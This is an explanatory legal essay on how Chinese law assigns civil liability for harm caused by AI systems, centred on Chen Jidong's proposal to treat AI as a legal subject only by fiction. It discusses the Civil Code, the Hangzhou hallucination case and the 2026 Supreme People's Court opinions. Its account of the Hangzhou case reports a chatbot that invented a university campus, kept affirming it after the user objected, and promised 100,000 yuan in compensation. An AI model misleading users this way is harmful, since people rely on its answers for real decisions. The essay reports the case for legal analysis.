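# Chen Jidong on Civil Liability for Harm Caused by AI Systems

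## Who is Chen Jidong, and which rules of Chinese law does he work with?

Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate someone else for harm. When an AI system causes the harm, that duty may fall on the developer, who built or trained the system; the deployer, who offers it to others or runs it in a business (usually called the "provider" in Chinese rules); or the user, who operates it or relies on its output. According to Wei Lin (2025) in *Rapport chinois*, the Chinese national report to an international conference on AI and law, no Chinese statute clearly settled which of them pays as of June 2025. Lin notes that the State Council put an AI bill on its legislative plan in both 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law written by the scholars Zhang, Yang and colleagues, lists situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable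 for misuse. In the meantime, Chinese lawyers rely mostly on the Civil Code, the general statute on private relations, which the National People's Congress adopted on 28 May 2020 and which took effect on 1 January 2021.

Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) is a Chinese private-law scholar who writes on the legal status of AI, the Civil Code and AI legislation. His article *论机器人的法律人格* ("On the Legal Personality of Robots") came out of Shanghai University's law school in May 2018, two years before the Code. It argued that the Chinese debate about robots should start from interpreting existing law. A later article on AI legislation, *Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*, appeared in the *Journal of Shanghai Institute of Socialism* in 2026.

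A lawyer who works from existing law approaches questions of compensation through the rules on torts, which are wrongs, other than breaches of contract, that give the victim a claim. In 2018 those rules were in the Tort Liability Law of 2009. The Civil Code kept most of them with small changes, and its tort provisions contain no special rule for AI.

### The tort rules of the Civil Code

One hypothetical case in the questionnaire that Lin answers helps show how the rules work. An AI system controls the water supply of a large farm. It misinterprets soil-moisture readings, floods several fields and destroys the crops, and the farmer wants compensation.

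The default is fault liability. Under the first paragraph of Article 1165, a person who infringes another's civil rights or interests through fault, and so causes damage, is liable. The farmer would have to prove an act or omission by the defendant, the damage, a causal link between the two, and fault. Fault means intention or negligence. According to Lin, a person is negligent if they carelessly failed to foresee harm they should have foreseen, or if they foresaw it and wrongly trusted that it would not happen. Chinese law regards an AI system as a tool, so the system cannot itself be at fault, and the court looks at what the people around it did. In Lin's account, the developer has a duty of care to see to the safety of the algorithm, the deployer to monitor the system while it runs, and the user to operate it lawfully. So the farmer might try to show that the developer never tested the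 controller with faulty sensor data, or that the company running it ignored an alarm.

Lin reports that Chinese law mainly applies a test of adequate causation, under which a court accepts a causal link only if the conduct and the damage are connected by reasonable probability. Courts are somewhat more flexible in tort cases and may also ask whether the damage would have happened without the conduct.

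The second paragraph of Article 1165 deals with presumed fault. The victim must still prove the damage and the causal link, but the defendant must prove that they were not at fault, and is liable if they cannot. Even in a hard case, a court may reverse the burden in this way only if a statute provides for it. The Code does so, for example, for hospitals that conceal or forge medical records (Article 1222) and for objects that fall from buildings (Article 1253). Outside the Code, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies presumed fault to anyone whose handling of personal information infringes a person's rights in it, so this is the presumption most likely to apply to an AI company. It would not help the farmer, whose loss does not involve personal information.

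Article 1166 concerns no-fault liability, which also applies only where a statute provides for it. The victim must prove damage and causation, and the defendant is liable even if careful. The Code applies this rule to pollution and "highly dangerous" activities, among others. Lin puts high-risk AI, such as autonomous vehicles and surgical robots, in the second group. This reading is contestable, because the Code's chapter on dangerous activities names nuclear facilities, civil aircraft, hazardous substances, work at height, underground excavation and high-speed rail, but not cars or software. A court could perhaps stretch the chapter's general opening provision, Article 1236, to cover such AI, but Lin cites no judgment that has done so.

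Product liability is the form of no-fault liability that matters most for AI. Under Article 1202 of the Code, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The Code does not define "defect", but Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines it as an unreasonable danger to persons or to other property, or a failure to meet a mandatory safety standard where one exists. The farmer would have to prove that the irrigation system was defective and that the defect caused the loss of the crops, but whether the developer had been careful would not matter.

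Five further articles fill in the scheme:

- Article 1203 gives the victim a choice between suing the producer and suing the seller. Whichever of them pays has recourse, meaning a right to recover the money, against the other if the other was responsible for the defect.
- Article 1204 extends recourse to third parties, such as carriers and warehouses, whose fault made the product defective.
- Article 1205 allows a person whom a defect endangers to demand that the producer or seller remove the danger.
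- Article 1206 applies to defects that come to light after sale. Producers and sellers must stop sales, warn customers or recall the product, and they are liable for any additional damage if they act late or ineffectively. A developer who learned after the first harvest that its controller misinterpreted wet soil, and sent out no correction, would fall under this article.
- Article 1207 adds punitive damages where someone knowingly makes or sells a defective product, or fails to take effective measures under Article 1206, and the result is death or serious damage to health. A flooded field would not qualify. A cancer that a diagnostic system missed might.

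Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, the producer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the scientific and technical knowledge of that time could not have revealed the defect.

Under Article 1173, a court may also reduce the compensation if the victim's fault contributed to the damage. Lin gives the example of a person who changes an AI system's parameters without authorisation. Where liability depends on fault, Lin thinks that intention or gross negligence of this kind can release the developer or deployer from liability altogether. Under no-fault liability, ordinary carelessness only lowers the compensation, as when a passenger in an autonomous car does not wear a seat belt.

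The farmer, as a customer, could also sue the supplier for breach of contract, but under Article 186 would have to choose between that claim and the tort claim. If the same water reached a neighbour's land, the neighbour would have no contract to rely on.

One party rarely builds an AI system alone, so the rules on multiple wrongdoers are likely to matter in many cases. These rules mainly distinguish joint and several liability, under which the victim may recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, from liability in shares. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from decided cases.

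| Article | Situation | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1168 | Two or more people commit the tort together | All, jointly and severally | A developer and a deployer agree to hide a failed safety test and install the controller anyway |
| 1169 | One person incites or assists another | Both, jointly and severally, with special rules for minors and others without full capacity | A technician knowingly helps a customer make a defamatory fake video |
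| 1170 | Several people do something dangerous and one or more of them cause the harm | Whoever caused it; if nobody can tell who did, all of them, jointly and severally | Two firms fly drones recklessly over a field, and one drone of unknown ownership hits a worker |
| 1171 | People act separately, and each act was enough to cause the whole loss | All, jointly and severally | One firm's valve software and another firm's pump software both fail, and either failure would have flooded the field |
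| 1172 | People act separately, and the loss has several partial causes | Each according to their share; equally if the shares are hard to determine | A sensor reads slightly low, and a controller from another firm does not check the reading |

The last row probably describes the ordinary AI accident best, and it is the least favourable to the victim. A victim who can recover only a share from each contributor has to find and sue all of them to be fully compensated, and bears the loss if one is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the wrongdoers bear that risk instead. A wrongdoer who pays more than their own share can claim the excess from the others under Article 178.

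### Autonomy and foreseeability

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning system derives its own rules from data, and its developers often cannot predict what it will produce for a given input. Lawyers usually call this autonomy when they discuss AI, and it makes any rule that depends on foresight hard to apply. If negligence means failing to foresee what one should have foreseen, a developer can answer that nobody could have foreseen the particular output.

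The strength of that answer depends on how a court frames the question. Hardly anyone could have predicted that the controller would flood these fields on this day, but it is easy to predict that a controller fed with noisy sensor data will sometimes get the soil wrong, and a careful developer would build in a limit on the flow of water. Lin leans towards the broader framing and holds that responsibility stays with whoever controls the system, because that person has a duty to anticipate what the technology may do. But Lin also accepts that defendants may reduce their liability by using algorithm logs or training data records to show that the behaviour was unforeseeable. These positions are hard to combine, because the defence becomes stronger as a system becomes less predictable, but unpredictability is also a reason not to let the system control the water.

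Lin writes that when an AI system strictly followed industry standards and still did damage, the law generally treats the duty of care as fulfilled and the damage as an unavoidable accident. Under fault liability, the farmer then recovers nothing. But Lin adds that past compliance does not protect a company that has let its safety measures go out of date.

Product liability does not depend on the producer's foresight in the same way, but a system's autonomy still matters to the producer's defences. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, the producer may argue that the dangerous behaviour did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that no test available at the time could have detected it.

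### Opacity and proof

The other difficulty is opacity, often called the "black box" problem. People can observe what goes into the system and what comes out, but cannot easily tell why a given input led to a given output. This is partly because the developer holds the training data, test results and logs. There is also a technical obstacle that a court order to hand over the files would not remove, because a log may show that the controller classified the soil as dry but not why.

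The farmer can show without any computer science that the system opened the valves and that the water destroyed the crops. Fault is harder to establish, because the farmer must connect the system's mistake to something careless that the developer or deployer did, such as using poor training data, and show that better data would have prevented the flood.

A product liability claim doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it does require proof of a defect. One wrong output does not prove an unreasonable danger, because every statistical system makes some mistakes. The farmer would need to know how often this one fails and whether a reasonable alternative design would have failed less, which usually means hiring experts. An article on how lawmakers should adapt the old Tort Liability Law to harm caused by AI, *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, identifies design defects in AI as especially hard to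 prove and proposes reversing the burden of proof on that point.

Lin goes further, saying that where a system has a known flaw, such as a missing safety certificate, courts would presume that the flaw caused the damage. In high-risk settings, they would presume the developer to be at fault and require the developer to disprove causation. This is doubtful as a description of current law, because Article 1165 requires a statute for every presumption of fault and Lin cites none for AI, so it is better read as a proposal. In September 2026, after Lin wrote, the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on how courts should assess liability for AI harm, as Sarah Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

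Opacity can even make it hard to identify the defendant. Wang Liming (王利明), a civil-law professor at Renmin University, made this point in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* (2018) ("New Challenges to Civil Law Scholarship in the Age of AI"), while the Code was still in preparation. He thought existing law could cope for the time being by holding a robot's creator or manager liable. But he distinguished robots from ordinary goods, whose producer is easy to trace. Because a robot runs on its own algorithm, he argued that the responsible person should be whoever devised the program, not automatically the manufacturer, and that this person may be very hard to identify if many people wrote the program together. One of his examples is a robot at a Shenzhen technology fair in November 2016. According to a newspaper report, it malfunctioned and smashed a glass stand without any command, and one person was injured.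 An injured visitor would have to find out whether the cause was the software, the hardware or a member of staff pressing the wrong button before choosing whom to sue.

Articles 1170 to 1172 help somewhat once the possible wrongdoers are in court, because they supply a rule for cases in which nobody can separate the contributions. They don't help a victim who cannot name a defendant or never learns that an AI system was involved. Xu Rongling (徐榕岭), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025) ("Conflicts and Corrections in the Attribution Logic of Tort Liability Legislation for Artificial Intelligence"), writes that the characteristic features of AI risk include damage that can be severe, information about the damage that is hard to obtain, and a high chance that the case never reaches a court.

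## Can the AI system itself be held liable?

Current Chinese law does not allow an AI system to be held liable. A victim can sue only someone with legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* ("On the Fictional Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence"), note that Chinese statutes recognise natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations, but have no rule for AI. So the farmer cannot sue the irrigation controller that flooded the fields.

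The courts take the same view. A Hangzhou court has found that AI is not a civil subject, and the Supreme People's Court declined to treat AI as a responsible actor in its guidance of September 2026 (the SPC opinions). That month Shangguan News (2026) published *人工智能的四个"时代之问"，中国如何作答* ("How China Answers the Four 'Questions of the Age' on AI"), in which an associate professor at Tongji University's law school writes that Chinese courts have always denied AI legal personality and placed responsibility on developers, operators and users. The reason given is that autonomy simulated by engineers is not moral agency and does not by itself lead to legal status. The byline gives the author's post but no name, so the essay is not evidence of Chen's own view.

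### The argument of the 2018 article

Chen's article *论机器人的法律人格* deals with whether the law should change. The journal's page lists the law school but no author, so the article's attribution to Chen is less firmly documented than that of his 2019 article with Peng Chengxin.

Chen notes that neither robots nor AI in general are currently legal subjects, but he observes that private law has tended to recognize more kinds of subjects over time, and he sees no technical obstacle to including robots. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil-Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence"), describes how the law changed its stance on slaves and women and, once commerce had developed, made companies legal subjects to encourage investment and trade. A company has neither a body nor a mind, so legislators evidently don't require either. This history shows that legislators could give a robot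 legal personality, but not that anyone would be better off if they did.

Chen then divides the foreign debate into object theories and subject theories. One object theory, product liability, treats the robot as a product, and another compares it to an animal. Under Article 1245 of the Civil Code, the keeper of an animal generally pays for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. The comparison is attractive because a dog, like a robot, acts on what it perceives without waiting for a command. A neighbour whose land the controller flooded could then claim from the controller's keeper without proving a defect. The farmer might be in a weaker position, because the farmer could be considered the keeper.

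He argues that object theories cannot cope with the rapid development of robots and their growing intelligence. He does not elaborate in the abstract, but he may have had in mind the defences that product liability allows the producer of a system that keeps learning. The comparison with animals is also problematic, because a keeper has little control over a system that the developer updates remotely.

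Other scholars drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. The article on adapting the old Tort Liability Law treats AI as a product and proposes to reform product liability by making designers liable without fault, alongside the parties already responsible, and by adding ethical norms to the test for a defect. If such reforms work, the shortcomings of the old product rules are not a reason to change the legal status of AI systems.

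Among the theories that treat AI as a legal subject, Chen names agency and electronic personality. Under an agency theory, the robot acts on behalf of its user, so a care robot that orders supplies binds the patient much as a human assistant would. Electronic personality gives the robot its own legal status. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), traces the idea to a European motion of May 2016 to class automated "workers" as electronic persons with certain rights, including copyright. In China, Guo Shaofei (2018) proposed a new category of legal subject in *"电子人"法律主体论* ("The Electronic Person as a Legal Subject"), arguing that even weak AI, which can perform particular tasks but lacks general human-level intelligence, already shows considerable autonomy.

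Chen objects that theories treating AI as a legal subject ignore how weak AI still was in May 2018. He and Guo therefore seem to have disagreed more about the technology's legal significance than about the technology itself. Chen's objection may weaken as machines improve, and his own solution allows for that.

### A legal fiction for specified situations

Chen concludes that AI should remain an object in principle, but that the law should use a legal fiction to treat it as a subject in specified situations. A legal fiction is a rule that treats something as what it is not, for a limited legal purpose. Article 16 of the Civil Code contains one, although Chen does not cite it in the abstract. To protect a future child's share of an inheritance or a gift, the article treats a foetus as having the capacity to hold rights, without settling when human life begins. If the child is stillborn, the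 law treats that capacity as never having existed.

A legal fiction about AI would likewise imply nothing about the machine's mind, so the limited abilities of AI in 2018 were no reason to reject it. Legislators could also extend the fiction to more situations as machines improved. Yang and Zhang would use it much more broadly, giving AI an independent legal personality and a registration system modelled on the one for companies. Chen, by contrast, would treat a robot as a legal object unless a rule provided otherwise.

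Chen's abstract does not list the situations, so it is impossible to know whether an irrigation accident would be one of them. The proposal is also in some tension with his method of starting from existing law. Interpretation supports his default rule that AI is an object, but Article 16 works because the legislature wrote it. A court that treated the controller as a defendant without a similar provision would be adding a fourth kind of subject to the three in the statutes, so the fiction probably needs legislation.

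Chen's 2019 article with Peng, *论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素* ("Factors in Assessing the Legal Personality of AI Agents"), addresses which machines might qualify for legal personality. Shi reports that Peng and Chen again found both the object theory and the subject theory flawed. They proposed will and property as the two substantive conditions for personality. A machine has a will, in their sense, if it can create new algorithms by itself or break free of the constraints of existing ones. They also thought it necessary to consider a formal condition, namely whether future legislation would let a machine acquire personality by meeting set requirements, such as registration.

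This extends the 2018 position in a way that matters to victims, because a registered machine is easier to identify and a machine with property has assets to compensate them. But the condition of will is hard to reconcile with the earlier article, where the advantage of a legal fiction was that nobody had to examine what the machine was capable of.

### Does a defendant need a will?

Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Status of AI Agents"), argues that robots lack the kind of will that legal responsibility requires. Feng says a legal subject must meet a factual condition and a normative one. The factual condition is the ability to exercise rights and perform duties. Someone with a right must know about it and be able to choose whether to use it, and someone with a duty must be able to recognise it and adjust their conduct. The normative condition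 is that the law has good reason to grant the status. Slaves, for example, met the factual condition, but the law denied them the status.

Feng's main example is a chimpanzee that takes another's banana, is beaten by its keeper and does not do it again. The animal has learned that the act leads to pain, but not that it was wrong. Feng thinks a learning machine can likewise connect actions with permissions and penalties and change its behaviour accordingly, but has no concept of "ought". A controller that rewrote its own watering algorithm might therefore have a will under Peng and Chen's test but still fail Feng's, because it would not understand that it owed the neighbour anything.

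Companies don't understand duties either, but Feng argues that they differ from robots because there is a human will behind what a company does. When a director signs a contract within the company's rules, the law attributes the director's act to the company. No human acts for a robot in this way. If the law attributes anything in the robot's case, it attributes the robot's conduct to the people responsible for it.

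Shi sees no theoretical barrier of this kind. People who lack the capacity for legal acts, such as small children, are still legal subjects, although it is hard to say they have the qualities that opponents of AI personality demand. Feng could reply that a guardian acts for the child, but a statute could appoint someone to act for a robot too. A better reply is that the law recognises a child as a person for the child's sake, whereas nobody in this debate proposes to compensate flood victims for the controller's sake.

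The argument about will is also weaker against Chen than against someone who thinks robots really are persons. Feng insists that an entity either has legal personality or doesn't, so even one with only a few rights must first qualify as a subject. Article 16 is a difficult case for that view, because a foetus has no will and still counts as a subject for some purposes. If the law can do this for an inheritance, it can presumably do it for a damages claim, so the important question is whether anyone would benefit.

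### Where would the money come from?

A court could order the controller to pay for the crops, but the controller owns nothing. Even with the controller's new status, the farmer would still need a ground for holding it liable. If that ground were fault, the farmer would have to persuade the court that a machine had been negligent, perhaps by comparing it with a controller that worked properly.

Feng considers three ways to fund compensation. The owner, producer or user could pay directly. They could set up a compensation fund, which would pay victims up to a limit. Or the law could require the producer or owner to buy insurance, as it does for motor vehicles. Feng points out that none of these requires the robot to have legal personality. In the first case the humans are the defendants, in the second the fund is itself a legal person, and in the third the insurance spreads the loss across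 society. This is the strongest part of Feng's argument, because it holds even if one rejects all of Feng's claims about will.

Shi describes how a robot could be funded to compensate victims. The robot would remain its owner's property but would also be a legal subject with limited capacity. Compulsory insurance would provide its first assets when it left the factory, much as registered capital does for a new company. The owner would hold the robot's earnings and could spend them, but they would become available to victims if the robot did harm. To protect investors, victims would be paid from the insurance before the earnings were used.

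After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot could no longer take part in civil activities. An owner who let an uninsured robot take part would be jointly and severally liable for all the consequences, and so would have a good reason to keep it insured.

How much the farmer receives depends heavily on the amount of cover. To use invented figures, suppose the flood destroys crops worth 3 million yuan, the policy covers 1 million, and the controller has earned 200,000 yuan. The farmer receives 1.2 million and is still owed 1.8 million. An ordinary product liability claim has no such ceiling, so if the farmer can prove a defect, the developer owes the full 3 million. Shi does not explain whether that claim would survive alongside the claim against the robot. If it did, the insurance would be a useful first payment, but otherwise the developer would pay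 only a premium instead of facing open-ended liability.

Feng uses a pet to make the same point about owners. If a dog were a legal subject, its owner could set aside a small sum as the dog's own property and tell a bitten passer-by that the dog could pay no more than that. Company law lets shareholders limit their losses in a similar way, but a bank that lends to a company can study its accounts or ask for security first. A passer-by has no such opportunity, nor does a neighbour whose field lies downhill from the controller. Capping losses also reduces safety, because the developer has less reason to test the product and the machine cannot be relied on to respond to the incentive in the developer's place.

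Some supporters of electronic personality see limited liability as an advantage because it encourages investment in AI. Feng accepts that society might tolerate a capped fund for that reason. But the cap is a subsidy that victims would help pay for, and lawmakers can debate it without treating the robot as a person.

Chen's legal fiction would protect developers from liability only if it made the AI system a defendant in their place, rather than an additional one. His default rule that AI is an object suggests that product liability would normally remain available, but he does not address this in the paper's abstract. A statute could settle the matter by preserving claims against developers, deployers and users. The fiction could then only help the victim, though perhaps not much. The clearest gain would be where nobody was careless and the product had no defect, so the farmer would otherwise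 receive nothing. Even then, compulsory insurance could pay for the crops without making the controller a legal subject.

A more useful legal fiction might be for a statute to treat the controller as an employee under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, without giving it any money of its own. That article makes an employer liable for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, so the company running the controller would have to pay even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Neither Chen's abstract nor Shi's summary of the 2019 article contains this proposal, but it would fit the idea of a fiction for specified situations, and the company could not use it to shift liability to the machine.

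Shi does not think the matter is urgent. In Shi's view, existing law can still deal with the problems that AI raises, including accidents involving self-driving cars. Shi knew of no scholar who had proposed dealing with such accidents by making the car a legal subject.

### Personification only to allocate risk

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, gives personification a narrower role in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"). Sun distinguishes an AI system's ability to carry out tasks from its ability to understand and judge, and thinks many current systems are much stronger in carrying out tasks. Legal responsibility has traditionally depended on understanding, judgement and control, which is why the law treats children differently from adults. Performing well therefore does not make an AI system a full bearer of legal responsibility, and in most cases the developer,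 deployer or user should remain liable.

But Sun also notes that the law can give a complex organisation or system a "responsibility interface", a point of contact through which others can hold it to account. If AI becomes highly autonomous, lawmakers might discuss creating such an interface through limited personification. The aim would be to assign responsibility and distribute risk more effectively, without granting AI the status of a subject.

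In practice this is close to Chen's fiction. Chen would call the machine a subject in specified situations and Sun would not, but both would have the law personify it for a limited purpose. Sun is clearer about the purpose, which makes the idea easier to judge. It succeeds if victims recover more reliably, or if the loss falls on someone better able to prevent or insure it. But Sun does not specify what the interface would own. If it had only a name and a registration number, the farmer would still need to recover compensation from the developer or deployer.

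## Does product liability or fault liability apply?

Chen is not known to have commented on this choice since 2018, either on generative AI in general or on the Hangzhou case and the SPC opinions. Chinese courts now reserve product liability, which he found inadequate in 2018, for AI built into physical goods such as cars. They generally apply fault liability to chatbots and other services that generate content.

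### What counts as a product?

Article 2 of the Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale. The irrigation controller easily fits this definition because a company made it and sold it to the farmer. The software is part of the device, so a programming error can make the whole controller defective. The farmer might instead have subscribed to an online service that read the soil sensors and sent a message when it was time to open the valves. Bad advice from that service could flood the same fields, but nobody would have sold the farmer a manufactured object.

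*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the Legislation on AI Product Liability"), a law-journal article, rejects tangibility as the test for whether something is a product. It treats the information an AI system generates as a possible product and proposes distinguishing AI products from AI services type by type. It also recommends that China draft its AI law and revise the Product Quality Law at the same time, so that the rules on safety and liability match.

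One reason to ignore tangibility is that a developer can run the same model inside a device or on a remote server, and a victim's rights should hardly depend on that choice. The difficulty is defining a defect. Engineers can test how well a controller does its one job, but a general chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so it is much less clear what a test should measure. The Hangzhou Internet Court relied partly on this difficulty when it refused to treat a chatbot as a product.

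### The Hangzhou case

The case concerned a hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a user surnamed Liang registered in March 2025 with a chatbot app whose operator had also developed the underlying language model. On 29 June, Liang asked about applying to a university. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the answer mentioned a campus that did not exist. Liang objected, but the chatbot's further replies affirmed that the campus was real. One promised 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The chatbot's output acknowledged the error only when Liang entered admissions information from the university's website. It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

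The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a case note by the lawyers Seagull Song and Wang Mo, cites a court announcement of 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. Parties to a Chinese civil case normally have fifteen days to appeal, so the judgment probably dates from the first half of December.

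The court first held that the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding. An AI system is not a civil subject, so it could not make a promise itself or act as the operator's agent or messenger. The operator had not used the chatbot to convey an offer and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. A user also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. Under this reasoning, the result could differ if a shop set up a chatbot to quote its prices, because the shop would then be using the chatbot to convey its own terms.

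On the tort claim, the court started from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which regulators issued in 2023 and which describe such apps as services. It gave four reasons for applying fault liability:

- A chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for quality inspection.
- The content that it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The operator cannot sufficiently foresee or control that content.
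- No-fault liability might overburden operators and hold back the industry.

The first reason is the most persuasive. The third fits product liability poorly, since a producer is liable for a defect whether or not it foresaw the accident. The fourth would apply equally to self-driving cars, which remain under product liability. Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, added in 浙江法治报 that traditional products have fairly fixed functions and risks, whereas nobody can fully reproduce a chatbot's individual outputs. That makes a single answer hard to inspect, but engineers can measure how often a chatbot gets a given kind of question wrong.

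The court then considered whether the operator had been at fault. Liang complained of a lost chance to apply and of the cost of checking the information and pursuing the claim. These losses were purely economic, so the court asked whether the operator had breached a duty of care, rather than treating the harm itself as a sign of wrongdoing. The farmer could more easily show wrongdoing at this stage, because flooded crops are damaged property.

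The court set out three duties. An operator must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and when important interests are at stake, it must warn them directly at the time. It must also take the industry's usual measures to make answers more reliable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, considers an operator at fault as soon as its system generates prohibited content, but thinks it need only make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy.

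The operator had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. According to Song and Wang, it had completed the required security filings and assessments. The court found that these measures were enough for a general-purpose chatbot, but indicated that it would demand more of services in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

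A standard based on industry practice is easy for judges to apply, but it defines care as whatever the industry usually does. If every operator omits an inexpensive check, none seems careless for doing so.

The claim also failed on damage and causation. Liang offered no evidence of having missed an application, and the court found that the false answer had not materially influenced any decision about where to apply. Product liability requires both elements too, so Liang would have lost even if the chatbot had been a product. The case is therefore a weak test of the choice between the two rules. Song and Wang regard it as an open question what precautions the law would require if a hallucination led to mental harm or death.

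Operators do not always win. Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* ("Technology Is No 'Exemption Card'"), mentions another case in which a court held the provider liable after an AI system hallucinated criminal charges. Such false accusations threaten a person's reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than a purely economic interest.

### Fault as the default in the SPC opinions

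The Supreme People's Court published its 24-article opinions, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), on 7 September 2026, and they took effect that day. As Zhao explains, they are a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but they carry considerable authority in practice because they guide every Chinese court in applying existing statutes. According to Jiang, the drafting group started work in 2025, studied decided cases and questions from lower courts, and consulted industry and academics. The court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, then reviewed the draft line by line.

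Under Article 3, courts must apply fault liability unless a statute clearly provides for no-fault liability or presumed fault. Article 1165 of the Civil Code already had this effect, so Article 3 changes little on paper. It matters in practice because it discourages judges from extending the exceptions by analogy, for example by classing an AI system as a highly dangerous activity, as Lin does. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, reads it this way in *规则转译* ("Translating the Rules", 2026) and adds that even high-risk uses of AI in medicine and finance lead only to a stricter duty of care for the provider. According to Zhao, the SPC's stated reason for Article 3 is that heavy liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

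Article 3 preserves the statutory exceptions to the rule, so the producer of a defective controller is still liable without fault, and a company that mishandles personal information must still prove that it was not at fault. Some summaries make the rule sound broader than it is. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), for example, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains it as meaning that there is no liability without fault.

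In judging fault, Article 3 directs courts to consider:

- the setting in which someone used the AI system;
- how autonomous it was;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were;
- its potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- what the developer, provider and others did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

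Considering what was technically possible improves on the Hangzhou test because it lets a court find a whole industry careless. If the farmer's online service could have checked its advice against the weather forecast at little cost, its competitors' failure to do so would be a poor excuse.

Other factors are harder to apply. Article 3 does not settle whether a high degree of autonomy counts for or against the developer, and it does not rank the factors. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the Courts to Fasten a 'Seat Belt' on AI"), Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, welcomes the opinions but thinks the standard for finding fault still needs to be more workable.

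Under the opinions' general principles, courts should distinguish general from specialised models, and open-source from closed ones, because they differ in how far their risks spread and how much control anyone has over them. A company that builds a model only for irrigation knows how farmers will use it and can test it on wet and dry soil. The developer of a general chatbot cannot test every question a farmer might ask, but it can warn farmers not to rely on the answers.

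### Defects in a system that learns

Product liability still applies to AI in a physical product. Sun Haoliang gives self-driving cars as an example and explains that generative AI mostly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. That distinction works well for Liang's university campus but less well for a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, because the injury is physical even though a person has to act on the answer first.

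Sun Haoliang reports that courts deciding whether an AI product is defective should consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn, and how much control the user has over it. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* adds the product's instructions, the influence of other products, and later updates.

The capacity to learn matters because the controller may behave differently in its third season, when it floods the fields, than it did when the farmer bought it. Suppose it adapts to each farm's sensor readings, and a faulty sensor gradually leads it to treat wet soil as dry. The producer could argue that the controller had no defect when it entered circulation. The farmer could answer that the original design allowed it to learn such behaviour, and that a fixed limit on the flow of water would have made it safe. The farmer's argument is weaker if the farmer chose the training data or switched off the limit,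 but stronger if the dangerous behaviour came from an update, because the producer then introduced the danger.

The producer's other likely defence is that the defect was undiscoverable at the time of release. The test is whether scientific knowledge at that time was enough to discover it, so the producer's own ignorance is no excuse. If engineers already knew that faulty sensors cause learning controllers to make errors, it should not matter that nobody predicted this particular flood. The defence is more plausible for a type of failure that researchers discovered only later.

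*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* proposes limiting this defence according to how risky the AI is, and requiring producers to keep monitoring their products. Article 1206 of the Civil Code already requires producers to act when a defect is discovered after sale, but a producer that collects no data on its products in use may never discover one. A duty to monitor would prevent producers from benefiting from not collecting that data.

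The article also suggests a presumption of causation. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. If the controller opens the valves itself, no human decision comes between the error and the flood. If an online service only advises the farmer to open them, a court has to decide whether the farmer's own decision was the real cause. A farmer who could see standing water in the field would have a weak claim.

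### Proving fault in an opaque system

The SPC opinions include measures to help victims whose opponents hold the evidence. Sun Haoliang's examples of such evidence are model parameters, training logs and operating records. A court can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain for objective reasons. If a party that controls electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason, the court may draw an adverse inference and presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. Courts should also use expert assistants and technical investigators, and Jiang reports that the adjudication committee's review led to an express duty to guide the parties in producing their evidence.

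The opinions go further for copyright. As Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, a copyright owner need only make an initial showing, for example that the AI system generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model operates. Judge Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, justified this on the grounds that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence. The farmer faces the same problem, but Li Jian presented the rule as one for copyright disputes.

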